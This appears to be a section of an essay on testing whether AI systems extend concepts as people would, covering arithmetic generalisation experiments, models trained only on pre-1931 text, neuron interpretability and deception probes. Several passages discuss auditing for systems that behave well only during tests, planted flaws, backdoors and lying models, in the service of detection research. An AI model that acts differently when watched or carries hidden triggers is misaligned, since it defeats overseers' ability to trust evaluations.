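Barman and colleagues gave 214 pairs of maths problems to ten open models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one pair, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write her income as (a − b − c)d, then use its own formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for other purposes and sells the rest for $17 each. On the ordinary test, where the models solved the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost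 the same, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a much larger difference.

With quantities of up to 13 digits, the larger model's score fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. These drops are weaker evidence about abstraction than they seem, because Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% on the same large numbers when it received the labelled quantities and didn't have to use its formula. Most of its trouble was probably with long arithmetic.

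The other tests also distinguished right answers from sound methods. On 500 geometry problems that stated the rule to use, OLMo-2-32B gave the right yes-or-no answer 57.4% of the time, but backed it with a correct derivation only 17.6% of the time. In the composition test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of single calculations right, but only 27.5% of combined ones when it had to answer immediately. When it wrote out the intermediate results, it got 97.2% of the combined ones right.

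For recursion, the models received a procedure for adding two numbers column by column and had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Ordinary slips would produce a similar decline. If each column went wrong independently and equally often, 90% accuracy at five digits would fall to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35. But the written steps show that the model mostly wasn't using the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a string of zeros where the digits of the answer belonged, then gave the right answer.

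### Where addition collapsed

The worst failures came from a different group of models, which Barman and colleagues fine-tuned on addition. The table shows how often each model got the sum exactly right, by how the length of the numbers compared with the longest it was trained on.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
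| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

These models had evidently learned something that depended on the length of the numbers. Occasional slips can't explain their results, because a system that got 1% of columns wrong would be right about 82% of the time on 20-digit sums and about 80% on 22-digit ones.

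Kripke's argument doesn't predict the collapse, though, since the sceptic would say the same about a model that added numbers of any length perfectly. The collapse is relevant to Goodman's question of how a particular learner will extend a concept, and another of the experiments helps answer it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about which digits line up in columns, its score on the longest sums rose from 0% to 34.2%. The training range was the same, so a change in inductive bias had changed how the model extended addition.

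The largest model in the table has seven billion parameters. Barman and colleagues tested none of the strongest current systems in any experiment, and they switched off the mode in which the Qwen models reason at length before answering. Their results show that a model can score highly without learning the rule, but they don't establish that this happens with today's best systems.

### Distance from training and agreement after discussion

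Addition problems get harder as the numbers get longer, so testers can move beyond the training data one digit at a time and see whether accuracy declines slowly or drops suddenly. Barman and colleagues warn that many benchmarks may be too close to the training data to reach the point where accuracy drops.

"Healthy" has no scale for how far a case is from familiar ones. By most measures of appearance, a mirror-imaged dog is very close to an ordinary one. Testers could instead count how many of the usual signs of health no longer occur together in a case, but they would have to decide which signs to count. A graded test can therefore show how a system handles the kinds of novelty its designers recognised.

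Cases that people can settle only by discussing them would be more informative about Miles's argument. Researchers could collect new cases on which people's first answers are evenly split, and have ten separate groups discuss each one. If nine or ten groups reach the same verdict, the machine's answer can be compared with it. If the groups split five to five, the outcome probably depends on accidents of the discussion, and the researchers should drop the case. The machine would have to answer before the discussions. On 40 cases with an agreed verdict, guessing would give about 20 matches, and the chance of guessing 28 or more correctly is less than 1%.

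A model that did well would have predicted the conclusions people reach by reasoning, since there was no majority in their first answers for it to copy. But this result would cover only cases that people can resolve within an afternoon.

### Models that stop in 1930

People have already settled many cases in the past, but the training data of ordinary language models includes the outcomes. Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. The model in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops before 1913. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar Polish-language project, the Ranke-4B models have versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

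Most published tests measure how much these models can anticipate. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave talkie examples of programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This extended the idea of an inverse, in a small way, to a subject that didn't exist in 1930.

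Moral and social concepts have had less attention. *ProgressGym* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used nine centuries of text and 18 historical models to set up several challenges, one of which is to anticipate moral progress. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had talkie complete sentences by judging a situation, such as a wife going out to work although her husband earns enough for both of them, and giving a reason. It adapted the sentences from opinion surveys, the earliest from 1936. To study living people, it had 240 participants try to predict the answers of either talkie or a modern model, and those who predicted talkie's answers came away with a less favorable view of the morals of a century ago. Researchers could use the same sentences to test concept extension by comparing talkie's answers with the public's survey answers, and then giving it the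 arguments that later changed people's minds.

Legal cases have clearer outcomes. In March 1931, about ten weeks after talkie's cutoff, the US Supreme Court decided in *McBoyle v. United States* that an airplane was not a "motor vehicle" under a 1919 law about stolen vehicles. A lower court had decided the opposite in 1930. Researchers could give a model the statute and both sides' arguments and ask for a ruling. One case would prove little, since a model that guessed would be right half the time, but a few dozen might show whether a model extends legal concepts roughly as judges later did. Even then, a model that disagreed with the court might have found another acceptable extension, since most of the people in Tobia's experiments called an airplane a vehicle.

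Such a test fails if the answer was in the model's training data. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because their filter had missed some modern material. They also used two Claude models to train it in conversation, which may have introduced some modern attitudes. TypewriterLM avoids the second problem because its makers took every answer in its conversational training from documents older than the cutoff. According to Yakura and colleagues, asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute, because this doesn't reliably suppress later knowledge.

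A series like Ranke-4B allows a further check because its versions have different training cutoffs. If only the versions with cutoffs after 1931 agree with the Supreme Court, they were probably trained on text about the decision. If the 1913 version agrees as often as the later ones over many such cases, it is more likely to be extending the concept.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for cases a system gets wrong instead of sampling cases at random. Searching finds rare failures far faster, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, and it may find none simply because the search was poor.

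One way to judge a search is to try it on systems with flaws that somebody has planted. Suppose auditors find nine planted flaws out of ten. They then examine a system that has, in their view, a 10% chance of behaving well only during tests, and find nothing. If a real flaw of this kind would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and the search never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

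0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Passing ordinary tests could never have lowered the probability that the system is flawed below 10%. A search that finds no flaws can, because it would probably have found one in a flawed system. The weak point of this inference is its assumption that real flaws resemble planted ones.

Auditors can also search the network itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the individual neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. They report that examining neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment and *backdoors* (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off).

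### Probes that learn the wrong concept

Looking inside a network can let researchers predict failures before they have the examples needed to test for them. If they found that the part of a classifier that responds to snow was producing the label "wolf", they could predict that it would fail to recognise wolves on grass before anyone had photographed one there. But they first have to know which part responds to snow, and they usually learn this from examples.

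A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, for instance to tell whether the network represents a statement as true. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false case above every true one scores 0. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), earlier probes for deception scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data.

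The same paper shows how such a probe can go wrong. A model has access to a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and must tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. When researchers trained probes only on conversations with allies, the truth and the answer the task called for were the same in every example. These probes scored close to zero on conversations with rivals because they had learned to track the prescribed answer instead of the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at the network's last layer, so the network did encode the truth.

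The probe has the same problem as the agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. The remedy is also the same, and it again requires someone to notice which two things the training examples fail to separate.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect flattering lies. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored only 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below guessing. A probe trained on every kind at once worked on all of them. This is good evidence that the network's representations of the different kinds have something in common, but it doesn't show that the probe would work on a kind of lie left out of its training.

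A probe that can read information from a network may not show what the network does with it. Barman and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra help in representing numbers. A probe could then read the last digit of a sum from the model's internal activity 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%, but the model got only 0.1% of the longest sums right.

Researchers also need to compare their findings with those from an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

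### Whether neurons have stable meanings

Probes would matter less if researchers could interpret a network's parts directly. For years most researchers thought this was impossible, because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

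In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. By this count, roughly 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

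Its account of how neurons acquire several uses is relevant to concept extension. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, rather like Armstrong's history of equality, but nobody could have predicted the last use from the first. Cammarata also found that image networks with fewer neurons form coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures. Wentworth would expect something like this if the world offers a limited set of concepts.

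A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The descriptions therefore held up beyond the examples they came from. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and their descriptions are most precise when a neuron is strongly active.

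Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A description based only on the texts that activate this neuron had missed the name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that explanations using neurons can be as compact as those using sparse autoencoders.

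Larger models still have more neurons to read for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more serious objection for concept extension. Researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate what they would do in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts the descriptions come from. A neuron for "healthy" might have one clear function across ten billion tokens of ordinary writing and still respond in an unexpected way to a mirror-imaged dog. The new results make it much easier to see which familiar concepts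 a network is using in such a case, but examining neurons cannot settle whether the network is using those concepts as people would want.

### What would count against each position

Each of the main positions makes some claim that a test could damage.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Because examples are ambiguous, machines will not extend concepts as people would | High scores on many kinds of case that arose after training, chosen by people who didn't build the system |
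| A machine can't do this without information about human values | A system trained only on value-free records that matches people where their purposes decide the case |
| Many different learners arrive at the same everyday concepts | Two good predictors, trained on different records of the same world, with no workable translation between their concepts of ordinary things |
| A particular method gives adequate extensions | Searches that keep finding answers nearly everyone rejects |
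| A particular cautious system never errs | One confident mistake |

A language model's success wouldn't be evidence against Miles's view, because the model's training text is full of information about values. A fair test would require training a system from scratch on something like the pilots' licences and flying hours, then having it classify a foreign pilot.

Comparing talkie with its "modern twin" is a promising way to test Wentworth's hypothesis. Levine and colleagues built the twin with the same design but trained it on text from the web. If the two models had incompatible concepts of a tree or a river, that would be a serious problem for the hypothesis. Researchers would have to choose the concepts beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could reply that any concept that failed to match was never a natural one. A good match would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the models'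 shared design might partly explain it.

Armstrong's hope is harder to test as a general claim, because another method might work no matter how many fail. A useful prediction therefore has to specify the method, the range of cases and the share of mistakes people would tolerate.

Testing cannot settle some of the claims. Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret every answer a system gives, right or wrong. Arvan is correct that infinitely many misaligned functions fit whatever researchers observe, even if a system behaves perfectly for a thousand years. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is mathematical, so experiments can only show how well a given assumption about people works in practice. And if a community has not decided which of three women is a child's mother, a survey can count opinions, but testers have no correct answer to compare with the machine's.
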